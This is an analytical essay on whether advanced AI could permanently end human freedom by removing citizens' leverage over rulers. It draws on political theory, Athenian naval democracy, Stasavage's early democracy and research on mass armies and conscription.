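# Could advanced AI end human freedom for good?

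## What freedom means here, and why it might depend on technology

States first formed about five thousand years ago, and for nearly all of their history most people living in them had no say in who ruled. That changed in much of the world over the last two hundred years or so, as elections spread and many countries extended the right to vote to nearly every adult. There is no agreed explanation for this change. One explanation is that industrial states needed millions of ordinary people to work in factories, serve in armies, pay taxes and carry out orders, and that this need gave people bargaining power, here called citizen leverage. If modern freedom depends on citizen leverage, then a technology that could replace those people would change politics as well as the economy. Advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, from research and administration to (with robots) physical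 labour and fighting, would be such a technology.

### Three senses of freedom

Political writers use "freedom" and "liberty" more or less interchangeably, and they use both words for at least three different things.

The plainest sense of freedom is freedom from interference. Isaiah Berlin (1969) called this "negative" liberty in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, a lecture he gave at Oxford in 1958. He defined it as the area within which a person can act without deliberate obstruction by other people. A man who cannot jump ten feet into the air, or who cannot read because he is blind, is not unfree in this sense. Berlin thought poverty counted as a loss of freedom only for someone who believes that other people's arrangements have caused it. By the same reasoning, a worker whose job goes to a machine has lost income, and perhaps status, but not necessarily freedom.

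A person can suffer no interference and still be in someone else's power. In *Digital Domination*, the political theorist Matthew Hamilton (2025) retells the standard example of a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone but could step in at any moment. The slave will probably still adjust his behavior to suit the master, so the master controls him without interfering. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this condition domination, in which the stronger party can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices that would otherwise be the weaker party's own. His definition excludes some interference, such as when a friend locks up an alcoholic's drink and the alcoholic is grateful. The remedy for domination is accountability, some means by which the weaker party can make the stronger one answer for what it does. Not every philosopher accepts freedom from domination as a separate kind of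 freedom, and Hamilton cites Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer as defenders of the view that freedom is simply non-interference.

Freedom here also includes the power to remove rulers. Berlin separated the question of who governs from the question of how far the government interferes. He classed the wish to share in governing as "positive" liberty, a broad category that also included self-mastery. The power to remove rulers is the part of positive liberty that an observer can check. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib draw on Karl Popper to argue that even quite ignorant voters can use this power. Voters do not have to know which policy is best, as long as they can tell that things are going badly and can vote out the people in charge without bloodshed.

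As a working definition, people are free when those in power cannot interfere with them at will and when they can remove their rulers. By this standard, people living comfortably on payments from a government they could not remove would be unfree, even if that government rarely interfered in their lives.

### What the data measure

Most of the long-run data cover only the democratic part of freedom, that is, whether most adults can vote their rulers out in fairly counted elections. Democracy and personal liberty often go together, but Berlin saw no necessary connection between them. A majority can vote liberties away, and a liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects largely alone.

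A falling democracy score is decent evidence that people are losing the power to remove their rulers, but a steady score is poor evidence that they are free. In *Is democracy a fad?*, Ben Garfinkel (2021) traced the last two centuries using Polity, a dataset widely used by political scientists, and remarked that it rated the United States of his day as less democratic than the United States of 1845. In 1845 the southern states held more than two million people in slavery, and women could not vote in national elections. Scores can also mislead about the future. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) warned that free voting might survive as a facade in some countries while the public's actual control shrank.

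### Three claims

The worry that AI could end freedom for good bundles together three claims, which need separate evidence.

One assumption is that freedom has historically rested on citizens' leverage, including the leverage their work gives them. If it has rested on something else, such as laws and habits or moral and religious conviction, then taking away people's work need not take away their freedom.

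It doesn't follow that advanced AI would remove that leverage. Goldstein and Salib give one reason why even superhuman AI might not make human work worthless. If AI labour is scarce and there is plenty of valuable work to do, it pays to leave some tasks to people even though an AI would do them better, and wages for those tasks rise with the value of the other work the AI is freed to do. The argument fails if people and AI compete for scarce inputs that people need to stay alive, or if talking to humans becomes so slow and costly for AI systems that hiring them isn't worthwhile. Work is also only one source of leverage, since a ruler who no longer needs workers may still need enforcers (the soldiers, police and officials who carry out orders).

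The final claim is that the loss of freedom would last. Freedom has disappeared before and come back. In the last two centuries, democracy went through one major retreat, in the era of fascism, and then recovered. Even if AI weakens citizens, we could still expect a recovery, unless AI also makes lock-in possible, meaning that a political order becomes so firmly fixed that nobody inside it can undo it.

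Advanced AI does not exist yet. As of October 2026, no system can do most of what people do for a living, and estimates of when one might are opinions. Garfinkel, writing in 2021, cited a survey in which the average AI researcher expected machines to be able to perform every human task within the next 150 years. In *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), a review of theories of democracy and of what automation would do to them, Moritz von Knebel regards large-scale automation as particularly likely within five to ten years. The two estimates are not quite comparable, because large-scale automation falls well short of automating everything. Even after machines first outperform people, workers keep some bargaining power for as long as adding a worker still helps. Harari gives the example of chess. For several years after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a human and a computer together played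 better than a computer alone, but programs later became so strong that the human partner no longer helped.

### A cycle or an end point

Long before anyone thought of automating most work, thinkers disagreed about whether freedom lasts. Polybius (about 200 to 118 BC) was a Greek from a prominent political family. According to the National Constitution Center, he went to Rome as a hostage in 167 BC and got to know the city's leading men. In the sixth book of his *Histories*, he described the order in which forms of government follow one another. One-man rule comes first and matures into kingship, which decays into tyranny. After the tyrant falls, aristocracy takes over and degenerates into oligarchy. The people, angry at the oligarchs' injustice, take revenge and set up a democracy. Democracy decays into mob rule, which leads back to rule by a single master.

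Polybius describes the slide into mob rule in the most detail. It begins with love of office and showy wealth. Ambitious men flatter the people, who come to feel wronged by the greedy and puffed up by the flattery, until they will no longer obey their leaders or even settle for equality with them. At that point, Polybius wrote, the state takes the finest-sounding name of all, "freedom and democracy", but in fact becomes the worst thing of all. He admired mixed constitutions, such as the one Lycurgus was supposed to have given Sparta, which combined kingship, aristocracy and democracy. On this view, neither free governments nor tyrannies are safe from the cycle, so no loss of freedom is permanent.

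Francis Fukuyama, an American political scientist, argued in a famous 1989 essay that liberal democracy is the last in the sequence of political systems. Wars and coups would go on, but no remaining rival could claim to improve on it. He still thought so twenty-five years later, in an essay that HotAir excerpted as *At the "end of history" still stands democracy* (2014). The only system he thought looked at all competitive was the "China model", which combines authoritarian government, a partly market-based economy and competent technocrats. Asked to bet, he said without hesitation that in fifty years China would look more like the United States and Europe than the other way round. He reasoned that the Chinese party's legitimacy depends on fast growth, which will slow as the country moves from middle to high income. His bet therefore depends on growth slowing. A government that could use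 machines to keep growth fast would not face the same problem, or at least not in the same form.

Garfinkel collected examples of how confidence in democracy's future has tended to follow recent events. In the 1830s, Alexis de Tocqueville found the advance of democracy so steady that he took it for the will of God. In 1984, the French writer Jean-François Revel suggested that democracy might be a brief parenthesis in history, already closing, with communism as its most dangerous enemy. The communist governments of eastern Europe began to fall five years later.

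### The argument from base rates

Garfinkel first set theories aside and looked only at the long-run record. States have existed for about five thousand years, and democracy has been spreading for about two hundred of them, or 4 percent. Before that, a few small states had democratic features, including some Greek cities that kept them for a couple of centuries, but such states tended to lose these features as they expanded or came under the influence of larger states. Two centuries is also not very long for a trend. Witch-hunting in early modern Europe took off near the start of the sixteenth century, killed at least tens of thousands of people, and had almost disappeared by the early eighteenth. Egyptians mummified their dead for about three thousand years and then stopped. Other trends have lasted so far, including Christianity, Islam and the state itself.

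Garfinkel first estimated a four in five chance that the share of people living under democracy will be substantially lower in a thousand years than it is today, assuming that at least a million people still exist and still largely govern themselves. On reflection, and partly because of readers' objections, he lowered this to 65 percent, a figure he described as mostly made up. He reasoned that if democracy spread mainly as a cultural wave, it will probably recede as such waves do. If it spread because the economy changed, its past rarity is a poor guide to its future, which depends on how the economy changes next. In that case he gave democracy even odds at best, and he saw automation as a reason to fear worse, since it could end elites' need for workers.

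Garfinkel wrote that centuries-long trends often reverse themselves, but the evidence for "often" is weak. A handful of examples is compatible with a rate of one in twenty, and nobody seems to have made the count. The data for one are improving. Peter Turchin's website describes Cliopatria, an open dataset of more than 1,800 political entities between 3400 BC and AD 2024. But it records states, events and rulers, so someone would still have to decide what counts as a trend and when one has ended.

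Much also depends on what we compare modern democracy with. If we include the whole human past and not just the age of states, autocracy may be the recent development, because the anthropologist Christopher Boehm held that until about twelve thousand years ago people lived in small bands with virtually no rulers. This is also disputed, since more recent research finds rank and inequality among many foragers. If we include only industrial states, democracy is fairly common. The record of personal liberty is no more encouraging than that of democracy. Berlin found hardly any discussion of individual liberty as a conscious ideal in the ancient world and thought it the exception even in the recent West. The base rate is a good reason not to take freedom for granted, but it cannot support a figure as definite as 65 percent, because choosing the right comparison requires a view about what causes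 freedom.

### Passing conditions, or institutions that adapt

Harari calls democracies "blips in history" and attributes their success in the twentieth century to technological conditions that may not last. The masses were vital to the economy and tried to turn that into political power. If the economy stops needing them, they may lose that power too. He thinks irrelevance is much harder to fight than exploitation, presumably because people whose work nobody needs gain nothing by withholding it. Democracies also handled information better than the Soviet Union did. With twentieth-century technology, nobody could process all the information a modern economy produces, so countries that spread decisions among many people made better ones. Harari thinks AI may reverse that advantage, because machine learning works better with more data in one place.

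Goldstein and Salib answer the point about information with an argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Much of what a central planner would need to know is revealed, or even created, only when people choose among real goods at real prices, so a bigger computer does not replace those choices. This is a good argument for markets but a weaker one for elections, since an autocrat can also leave markets alone.

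Von Knebel reaches a position close to Harari's, but more systematically. He draws from the research literature three conditions that led elites to share power: economic growth that narrowed the gap between rich and poor, reliance on mass armies, and the rising value of educated workers. Three others helped established democracies last: their economic performance, their record in war, and the quality of their decisions. He considers how automation would affect each of the six conditions and finds cause for concern in every case. He thinks the advantage in decision-making is the most likely to disappear.

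Some of the evidence for this argument is thin. Studies have reached different conclusions about whether democracies innovate more than autocracies, and von Knebel concedes that democracy is too young to offer many cases for comparison. He also doubts the popular idea that rulers gave way because they feared an armed populace, since there is little correlation between widespread gun ownership and democracy. He suggests that autocracies that no longer need their people but still provide them with basic services might be the most stable of all, because they would have popular support.

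Goldstein and Salib reply that forecasts of this type have failed before. Early in another economic transformation, Karl Marx identified real dangers, including downward pressure on wages and the concentration of capital and power, and predicted that they would lead to a crisis. Instead, Goldstein and Salib write, wages rose far above their level in his day, inequality fell and political power spread more widely. Democratic governments built welfare states and broke up monopolies such as Standard Oil, while markets created jobs that nobody could have foreseen, such as ultrasound technician. They expect something similar with AI. If machines displace most workers, most voters will want redistribution, and elected governments respond to what most voters want. But institutions would need updating, perhaps radically. For instance, if AI systems could vote, whoever could buy the most computing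 power might be able to run enough of them to form a majority.

The comparison with Marx is less decisive than it looks. Throughout the period when liberal institutions adapted, employers needed workers and states needed soldiers. The institutions may have been good at adapting, or people with leverage may have forced them to adapt. The history of the industrial democracies cannot easily show which, because these countries had both liberal institutions and people with leverage. Better evidence would come from places that had free institutions even though their rulers could have managed without most of the citizens, or places where the state could not do without its workers but they were never free.

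## Athens and other early democracies

Athens governed itself through an assembly open to every adult male citizen from the end of the sixth century BC until 322 BC, with two short breaks. It owed its power to a fleet of triremes, warships with three banks of oars, and many of the rowers were poor citizens. Women, slaves and resident foreigners had no vote, although the city depended on their work too.

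### Weapons and constitutions

Aristotle, who taught in Athens in the fourth century BC, believed that the way a city fought helped decide who ruled it. He reasoned that a country suited to cavalry was likely to have a strong oligarchy, because only rich men could afford to keep horses. Hoplites, the heavy infantry, bought their own armour, which excluded the poor but not men of middling wealth. In one passage Aristotle linked hoplites with a milder kind of oligarchy, but in another he wrote that as they grew stronger more men had a share in government, and that earlier Greeks had called the result democracy. He considered light troops and rowers, who needed little equipment, wholly democratic.

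Aristotle also explained how military service could turn into political power. In his view, whoever wins a city's battles gains standing and wants a larger say. The common people who rowed at Salamis, where the Greeks beat the Persian fleet in 480 BC, strengthened the Athenian democracy. At Argos, the notables distinguished themselves in a land battle and then tried to put the democracy down. Oligarchs who do not trust their own people have to hire mercenaries, whose general may make himself tyrant, as Timophanes did at Corinth. To avoid this, he wrote, some oligarchs give the people a share in government because they need the people to fight.

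Historians still dispute the claim about infantry. Victor Davis Hanson, who connects hoplites with broad citizenship, points to Boeotia, a region bordering Attica where the property requirement for citizenship was low. In *Collections* (2026), the military historian Bret Devereaux objects that Boeotia also had unusually many light infantry, drawn from an unusually poor peasantry, and that these soldiers may explain the low requirement.

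The argument about rowers has better support, some of it from an enemy of democracy whom scholars call the Old Oligarch. *The Old Oligarch* (2012) dates his *Constitution of the Athenians* to after 446 BC and probably before 424. In it, he describes the poor as the worst people in the city but thinks they are right to have more than the rich, because "it is the people who man the ships and impart strength to the city".

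In 411 BC the crews used this strength against the Four Hundred, a group that had set up an oligarchy in Athens while much of the fleet was at the island of Samos. The classicist David Rosenbloom describes how the men of one ship, the *Paralos*, all of them free citizens, took a leading part in the resistance. The fleet formed its own democratic government, removed generals and captains it suspected of siding with the oligarchs, and resolved to preserve the old constitution. The Four Hundred, who did not control the fleet, fell within months.

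Salamis itself is weaker evidence, because Athens already had a popular assembly before it built its great fleet, so the rowers' role cannot explain how the democracy began. The rowers also did not gain power immediately after the victory. According to the *Athenian Constitution*, a history attributed to Aristotle that one of his pupils may have written, an aristocratic council called the Areopagus dominated the city for about seventeen years after the Persian wars, having gained prestige by paying the crews to board the ships.

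### How many of the rowers were citizens?

Samuel Eddy, calculating the cost of an Athenian squadron, allowed 170 oarsmen per trireme, or 10,200 for sixty ships. Citizens could have filled those places. But Thucydides says in *History of the Peloponnesian War* that Athens had 300 triremes fit for service in 431 BC, which would have needed 51,000 rowers. According to a later passage in the 1914 translation, 250 ships were on active service in a single summer, and these would have needed 42,500 rowers.

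Even if every citizen had taken an oar, Athens could not have manned all 300 ships. The classical scholar A. W. Gomme estimated in 1933 that the city had about 40,000 adult male citizens in 431 BC, according to *Can the population of Sparta and Athens be calculated?*, a page on the hobbyist site Ancient Greek Battles. Any such figure is rough, and this one includes the old, the rich and the men serving as hoplites.

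Foreigners and slaves filled the remaining places at the oars. Eleven fragments survive of an inscription that once listed the full crews of several triremes. Taisuke Okada, in *Some notes on IG I3 1032*, explains that it sorts the rowers into citizens, foreigners and slaves, and that the share of non-citizens is high, though it varies from ship to ship. On some ships more than half the rowers were slaves. The surviving parts of four crew lists are too little evidence for a fleet-wide average, but they show that not all rowers were citizens.

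Citizens may still have been hard to replace. Shortly before the war, Athens' enemies proposed to borrow money from the temple treasuries at Delphi and Olympia and lure the foreign rowers away with better pay. Pericles answered that this would be a disaster only if the Athenians could not man the ships themselves. The Old Oligarch lists steersmen, boatswains, lookouts and shipwrights among the men who make the city strong. Rosenbloom notes that these specialists were mainly Athenian, and a few hundred good steersmen would have been harder to hire than oarsmen.

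Athens still poses a problem for the theory, because it needed its resident foreigners and slaves but did not give them the vote. The Old Oligarch complained that in Athens one could not strike a slave or a resident foreigner, and he attributed this to the city's dependence on the foreigners' trades and the slaves' earnings. In 406 BC, when Athens was desperate for crews, it freed slaves who agreed to row, and ancient writers report that these rowers received citizenship. This was an emergency measure and did not end slavery.

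Women's work was just as necessary but brought them no political rights. Being needed gives people power over their rulers only if they can refuse to work, preferably together, without being ruined or killed. Citizen rowers could do that because the law already protected them and hundreds of them served together. Owners could beat their slaves, and most Athenian women worked in separate households under the authority of a father or husband.

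Other naval powers are evidence against a simple link between galleys and democracy. Rosenbloom (2024), in *Naval Service and Political Power in Classical Athens*, points out that Sparta and Corinth kept navies with no visible effect on their constitutions. Their rowers were slaves, mercenaries and free non-citizens, so these cases show only that a state can have a fleet without giving its poor citizens leverage. Venice is harder to explain, because free, paid men rowed most of its war galleys for centuries while a hereditary nobility kept control of the government.

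### Democracy with hired rowers

Rosenbloom goes further and argues that the more poor citizens rowed, the less power they had. A man at sea could not attend the assembly or sit on a jury, and the oligarchs of 411 BC acted while thousands of the poorer citizens were away. He thinks the growth of democracy after 462 BC depended on what poor citizens did as jurors and in the assembly, rather than on their rowing. Athens began to pay jurors in the 440s, which gave poor men over thirty a reason to stay at home. The *Athenian Constitution* puts the number of jurors at 6,000.

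By the fourth century BC, Athens could hire many of the rowers it needed. Vincent Gabrielsen (2026), in *Fleet Dispatches in Fourth-Century BC Athens*, finds that the city used both conscripts and hired crews, and that its port usually had plenty of rowers for hire. In 362 BC one captain found his conscripted citizens few and incapable, and hired better men. The orator Demosthenes complained that the Athenians would decide to man the fleet with resident foreigners and slaves who lived apart from their masters, then with citizens, then change their minds again. Gabrielsen thinks Demosthenes exaggerated the disorder, but the complaint makes sense only if either kind of crew could row the ships.

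Athenian democracy grew stronger even as the fleet relied more on hired crews. From the 390s BC Athens paid citizens to attend the assembly, and after 403 BC the democracy lasted some eighty years without another oligarchic coup. This suggests that the poor did not hold power only because the fleet needed them. It is perhaps the best ancient evidence that free institutions can outlive some of the conditions that strengthened them.

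However, Athens is evidence only about a partial loss of leverage. The city still conscripted citizens in emergencies, and the men it hired had leverage too, because they could desert during campaigns, which Gabrielsen calls the real problem. No Athenian oligarch had a fleet that could sail without human crews, so the case doesn't show whether the city's laws and habits would have been enough on their own.

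### Defeat by Macedon

Athens led a Greek revolt against Macedon after the death of Alexander the Great in 323 BC, and lost. Plutarch's *Phocion* (translated 1919) records the terms set by Antipater, the Macedonian regent. Athens had to hand over the orators Demosthenes and Hypereides, pay for the war, accept a garrison on the hill above its port, and go back to a constitution with a property qualification. Plutarch writes that more than 12,000 citizens lost the vote because they were too poor, and that some left for land Antipater offered in Thrace.

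Most of the citizens probably lost their rights, though the figures are uncertain. Mogens Hansen (2006) argues that Athens had about 30,000 adult male citizens in the fourth century BC, while other historians prefer 20,000. Plutarch says 12,000 were disfranchised, which would be a clear majority of 20,000. Historians who accept the total of 30,000 can cite Diodorus, another ancient historian, whose manuscripts put the disfranchised at 22,000.

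Macedon ended Athens's democracy by conquering the city. New ways of fighting, above all with long pikes and well-drilled cavalry, had helped Macedon become a great power, so technology played some part in its victory. But technology had not made ordinary Athenians useless to Athens, whose fleet still needed large crews. The city voted to prepare 240 ships for the war, though it may never have sent out that many, and it had recently begun to add larger types that needed more men than a trireme.

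From 322 BC, the people who controlled Athens no longer depended on Athenians. Antipater's soldiers and revenue came from elsewhere, so a rowers' strike would hardly have troubled him. In that limited sense, the episode supports the theory of citizen leverage.

### What rulers could see

The political scientist David Stasavage offers a different explanation that starts from what rulers knew in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020). He uses "early democracy" for government in which a ruler had to seek consent through a council or assembly. In the Democracy Paradox interview *David Stasavage on Early Democracy and its Decline* (2021), he said early democracy seems to have emerged independently in a great many societies. One of his examples is the Huron of North America.

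A ruler who cannot tell how much grain a village has grown loses revenue if he demands too little, and if he demands too much, the villagers may hide the crop or move away. Without officials, he can't collect it anyway. He has to bargain with people who know the size of the harvest, and they can ask for a say in return. According to Clay Wescott's (2021) review of Stasavage's book, Stasavage finds early democracy where settlements are small, people are scattered, taxes are low and people can leave.

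On this account, the tools of civilisation often helped rulers govern without consent. Writing, geometry and accounting reduced what the Cato Institute's review of the book calls society's "information advantage" over its rulers, and dense populations were easier to watch. *Review of The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (Richardson, 2023) gives some of the evidence. Under the Third Dynasty of Ur, in Mesopotamia, the few people who could write used writing to control the many. In China, knowledge of soils and intensive farming was already advanced under the Shang dynasty, and a standard script in the third century BC let officials communicate over long distances.

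Taxes are Stasavage's most concrete evidence. A blog summary, *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2022), gives his figures: at their height, Song China took about 10 percent of annual economic output in taxes and the Abbasid Caliphate 7 percent, while medieval European rulers took barely 1 percent. Conquerors in China or the Middle East could take over an existing bureaucracy, but western Europe had none after the fall of Rome, so its kings had to call assemblies. The figures fit his theory but don't prove it, because an assembly that can refuse taxes will also keep them low.

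The rulers of Song China depended on their farmers, but the farmers had no vote and no way to remove them. If Stasavage is right, freedom depends less on how much a ruler needs his subjects' work than on whether he can get it without their cooperation. An AI system that could measure and collect what people produce would then threaten freedom even if everyone kept their jobs. China's use of AI in policing makes this possibility less remote.

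Athens only partly fits the theory. The Greek city-states grew up after the palace kingdoms of the Bronze Age had collapsed and their clerks and script had disappeared, much as European assemblies grew up after the fall of Rome. But Athens at its height had many records and officials. The *Athenian Constitution* counts some 700 magistrates at home, and the naval records that Gabrielsen uses specify deadlines, fines and who was responsible for which equipment. Measurement helps whoever controls the officials doing it. In Athens those officials answered to the citizens, and many held office for only a year.

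The theory accounts fairly well for the exclusion of women and slaves. A ruler who wants to know what a farm produces can ask the head of the household, who supervises everyone else on it, and doesn't need to consult the rest. Escape also mattered, because it could bring a slave better terms or freedom, though it was unlikely to bring a seat in the assembly. When a Spartan army built a fort at Decelea, close to Athens, large numbers of slaves ran away to it. The ancient figure of 20,000 may mean only "a great many".

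Corinth and Venice are less of a difficulty for Stasavage, because his early democracy can be quite narrow. His critics object to this flexibility. Another review, the Kirk Center's *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, criticizes him for putting hundreds of very different states under one flattering label. The political theorist John Keane makes a related charge in his *Book review*, comparing the book to a map that obscures the realm it is supposed to represent. A king who had to consult his barons was weaker than one who did not, but most of his subjects had no more power to remove him than an emperor's subjects had. The theory is a strong account of what limited rulers' power, but it explains much less about why the poor ever had a vote.

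### A cycle, or a rise and a fall

Greek cities moved back and forth between democracy, oligarchy and tyranny, but not in the fixed order of Polybius's cycle. Aristotle lists democracies that fell because popular leaders attacked the rich until the rich united against them, as at Cos, Rhodes and Megara. He also lists oligarchies that gave way to democracy after the oligarchs quarrelled among themselves, and tyrannies that arose from both democracies and oligarchies.

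Athens lost its democracy in 411, 404 and 322 BC and recovered it each time. Its own citizens restored it the first two times, first through the fleet at Samos and then through exiles who fought their way back in 403. The later recoveries depended on Macedonians. According to a textbook history on Ellopos, Polysperchon, Antipater's successor as regent, proclaimed the Greek states free and abolished the oligarchies Antipater had set up, because he wanted the states' friendship against a rival. Another warlord soon put Athens back under a narrower government, and a third warlord restored the democracy in 307 BC.

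There was something like a cycle while the cities were independent and their citizens could fight for control of them. Once large monarchies, and later Rome, had absorbed the cities, a revolt inside one could no longer settle who ruled it. The wider pattern looks like a rise and a fall. Assemblies became important again in medieval Europe, many centuries later. If Stasavage is right, they returned because the Roman state had collapsed and left its successors without a bureaucracy, not because anyone had reformed it from within.

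## Mass armies, and the drones that may replace soldiers

In the 1950s the sociologist Stanislav Andreski built a general theory on the idea, which Aristotle had applied to Athenian rowers, that the people who do the fighting get a share of the power. He argued that inequality depends partly on a society's military participation ratio, the share of its population that serves in the armed forces. A ruler who relies on a few specialists, such as knights in armour, can treat everyone else badly, but one who relies on a large part of the population has to be more careful. His starting point, according to History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski*, was that economic power ultimately derives from the ability to compel people by violence, which he considered the only irreducible kind of power.

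### Why a ruler might pay soldiers with votes

A ruler who hired a million soldiers at the going wage would have to set taxes so high that they damaged the economy. Conscription avoids this because it is in effect a tax collected in labour instead of money. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, trace this argument to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick.

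But conscripts can hide, desert or fight badly. Early modern armies recruited mostly among the poor and punished shirkers and deserters very harshly. A very large army has to recruit more widely. The political scientist Margaret Levi argued that people accept a burden more readily if they believe everyone else is bearing it. This gives the ruler another reason to conscript the middle classes. He is then asking almost every family for a son, and many will want something in return.

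He could promise them money, as governments often have. But once the war is over and the soldiers have gone home, he no longer needs them and may not pay. This is a commitment problem, in which a promise is hard to believe because the person making it will later have both the power and a reason to break it. The vote helps solve it because soldiers who can vote can punish a government that cheats them. Von Knebel, drawing on work by the economists Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni, regards the vote as the most credible way for elites to commit to compensating the people they sent to war.

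### Railways made armies larger

The argument applies only when rulers need a great many soldiers, and for most of history they could not have used that many. Before railways, food was hard to carry, so most armies lived off the surrounding land, which limited their size. Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. Trains could carry millions of men and their food, and the telegraph let generals command them.

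Onorato and colleagues measured the effect on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Their dataset covers 443 country-years of war and includes army size as a share of population, which is close to Andreski's ratio. The averages show that the twentieth century was unusual.

| Century | Average army in wartime | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
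| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

They dated the change to 1859, when France first made major military use of railways in its Italian campaign. From then on, wartime armies were on average about two million men larger, and the share of the population in uniform was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, which they chose as the date when cruise missiles became effective, the share fell by 2.0 points, almost to its level before the railways. A state that can hit distant targets precisely has less reason to send masses of men towards them. Soviet planners were worrying about this by the late 1970s, because their plan for a European war depended on pushing a mass army quickly westwards.

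There is good evidence that railways helped armies grow. An extra thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more troops in wartime. Research on the period suggests that governments expecting war mostly took control of existing lines instead of laying more track, so the link probably isn't just a result of warlike states building more railways. British figures also support the link. Between 1813 and 1917 the army grew by more than 1,200 percent, while the navy, which had no use for trains at sea, grew by a little over 150 percent.

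The evidence on missiles is weaker. Great powers have fought few wars since 1970, and the link between missiles and smaller armies disappears if the two world wars are left out. Onorato and colleagues got similar results when they replaced cruise missiles with nuclear weapons in their analysis. Armies may therefore have shrunk because nuclear powers avoided fighting each other, rather than because precise weapons had made soldiers unnecessary.

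Many scholars have instead dated the mass army to the French Revolution, when the government declared a *levée en masse* in 1793, obliging citizens in general to defend the country. On this view, the idea of the nation in arms mattered more than any machine. But Onorato and colleagues found no significant increase in the size of the great powers' armies after 1789. France itself had 732,474 soldiers in 1794, about twice its previous peak in 1747, but they made up only 2.7 percent of the population, and the share soon fell back to ordinary eighteenth-century levels. Napoleon raised it to 2.7 percent again in 1812, about a sixth of the 1918 share.

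Service was also less equal than the slogan implied. Napoleon let wealthy men pay for replacements, a practice France ended only in 1872. With the partial exception of Prussia, the European powers made conscription universal only after they had railways: Austria in 1868, Russia in 1874, France in 1905 and Italy in 1907. Patriotism probably still mattered. Onorato and colleagues used literacy as a rough measure of nationalism and found that it went with larger armies where railways were plentiful. But if their account is broadly right, rulers depended on millions of soldiers for only about a century, and technology, which created that dependence, could also end it.

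### Did the soldiers get the vote?

In *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) looked for the bargain of military service for the vote in countries where some men still lacked the vote. Their data covered 1,371 country-years and 47 extensions of the male franchise, from Portugal in 1834 to Brazil in 1985. Without conscription, the chance of an extension in a given year was about 1.5 percent, whether or not the country was at war. With conscription, it was 11.9 percent in wartime and 2.3 percent in peacetime, though the peacetime difference was not statistically significant.

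The same study gives some reason to think the link is not just a side effect of wartime upheaval. Almost no state conscripted women, so if states were trading the vote for military service, conscription should not have led to separate extensions of the vote to women. Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and these extensions after controlling for other influences. In 1917, when conscription was unpopular, Canada came close to making the trade explicit by giving the vote to everyone serving in its armed forces, including nurses and soldiers under 21.

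Conscription might also lead to reform because it gives weapons and training to large numbers of men who might revolt. If so, the danger should be greatest just after a war, when the soldiers are no longer busy with a foreign enemy, and it should lead to reforms that go beyond the vote. Ingesson and colleagues found no sign that conscription made a transition to democracy more likely, even just after a war. Their results fit a bargain better than fear of revolution, though with only 47 extensions of the vote, the wartime estimate must rest on a small number of cases.

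The vote also did not always give men the power to remove their rulers. The German Empire of 1871 conscripted men and let those over 25 vote, but until the last weeks of the First World War the emperor could choose a chancellor without parliament's agreement. Conscription has not protected democracies from coups either. Argentina had conscription when soldiers overthrew its elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and conscripts took part in the Chilean coup of 1973. Ingesson and colleagues suggest that officers' attitudes matter more. A conscript unit relies heavily on its professional officers, and ordinary soldiers find it hard to organise a refusal.

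### Buying weapons before society could bargain

Most of the favourable examples come from Western Europe, which may be a poor guide to the rest of the world. *Jumping the Gun* (Hariri and Wingender, 2023) traced 29 military technologies between 1820 and 2010 and found that they spread faster than economic development. In Western Europe the two had developed together. Krupp and Vickers, for example, were steelmakers that went into armaments, and Henry Bessemer developed his process for mass-producing steel to make stronger guns. Governments there acquired better means of repression at about the time workers and the middle classes became strong enough to make demands.

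Elsewhere, rulers could buy modern weapons before their countries industrialized. Hariri and Wingender call the result a "coercive imbalance" in *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness* (JOP Blog). Rulers could entrench themselves while demand for political reform was still weak. Modern arms also reduced their need for conscripts and for the taxes to pay them, so they had less reason to offer representation in exchange.

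*The Perils of Modern Arms*, by Hariri and Wingender, estimates that among autocracies with similar incomes, those with more advanced weapons than the median were half as likely to become democracies. Resistance movements significantly raised the chance of democratization only where the government's weapons were not ahead of the country's economic development.

Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because a dictator who is determined to stay in power may also buy more weapons. Hariri and Wingender tried to get round this by using the dates when new weapons were invented and the way they spread geographically, which no single ruler controlled. That helps, but neighbouring countries influence each other's politics in other ways too. *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) explains that the data record whether a state used a weapon, not how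 many it had. The data also don't show whether soldiers would fire the weapon at their own people.

### Conscripts without rights, and rights without conscripts

Some of the largest conscript armies in history have served dictators. Russia made conscription universal in 1874, when the tsar ruled without an elected parliament. The Soviet Union later drafted millions of people but never let them vote the Communist Party out. Communist China introduced universal conscription in 1953.

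One explanation is that rulers can reward soldiers with something other than freedom. Onorato and colleagues point out that a mass army may require equal rights but not extensive ones. In the 1940s, Chinese peasants fought for the Communists after land reform had ended their landlords' privileges. The peasants gained a good deal, but not the power to remove their new rulers. The sociologist Yagil Levy calls a group's ability to turn military service into rewards in civilian life "convertibility", and he treats the participation ratio as only one of five variables that affect it.

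Soldiers in a desperate war may also have little bargaining power. If they abandon their posts, they may topple their own government and then be defenseless against the enemy. Soviet soldiers in 1941 had strong reasons to fight the Germans whatever they thought of Stalin. So the ratio indicates how badly a ruler needs soldiers, but not whether they can safely refuse to serve.

The opposite problem is that democracy spread widely while armies were shrinking. In April 1974, officers tired of fighting colonial wars overthrew the Portuguese dictatorship. Over the next 25 years, elected governments replaced dictatorships in much of southern and eastern Europe, Latin America, Asia and Africa. Our World in Data's *The rise of electoral democracy* counts 176 countries with elected parliaments and governments at the peak in 2016, and 165 in 2025. Meanwhile, conscription went into what Asal, Conrad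 and Toronto (2016) call a "precipitous decline" after the Cold War. If rulers granted votes only because they needed soldiers, they should have become less willing to grant them.

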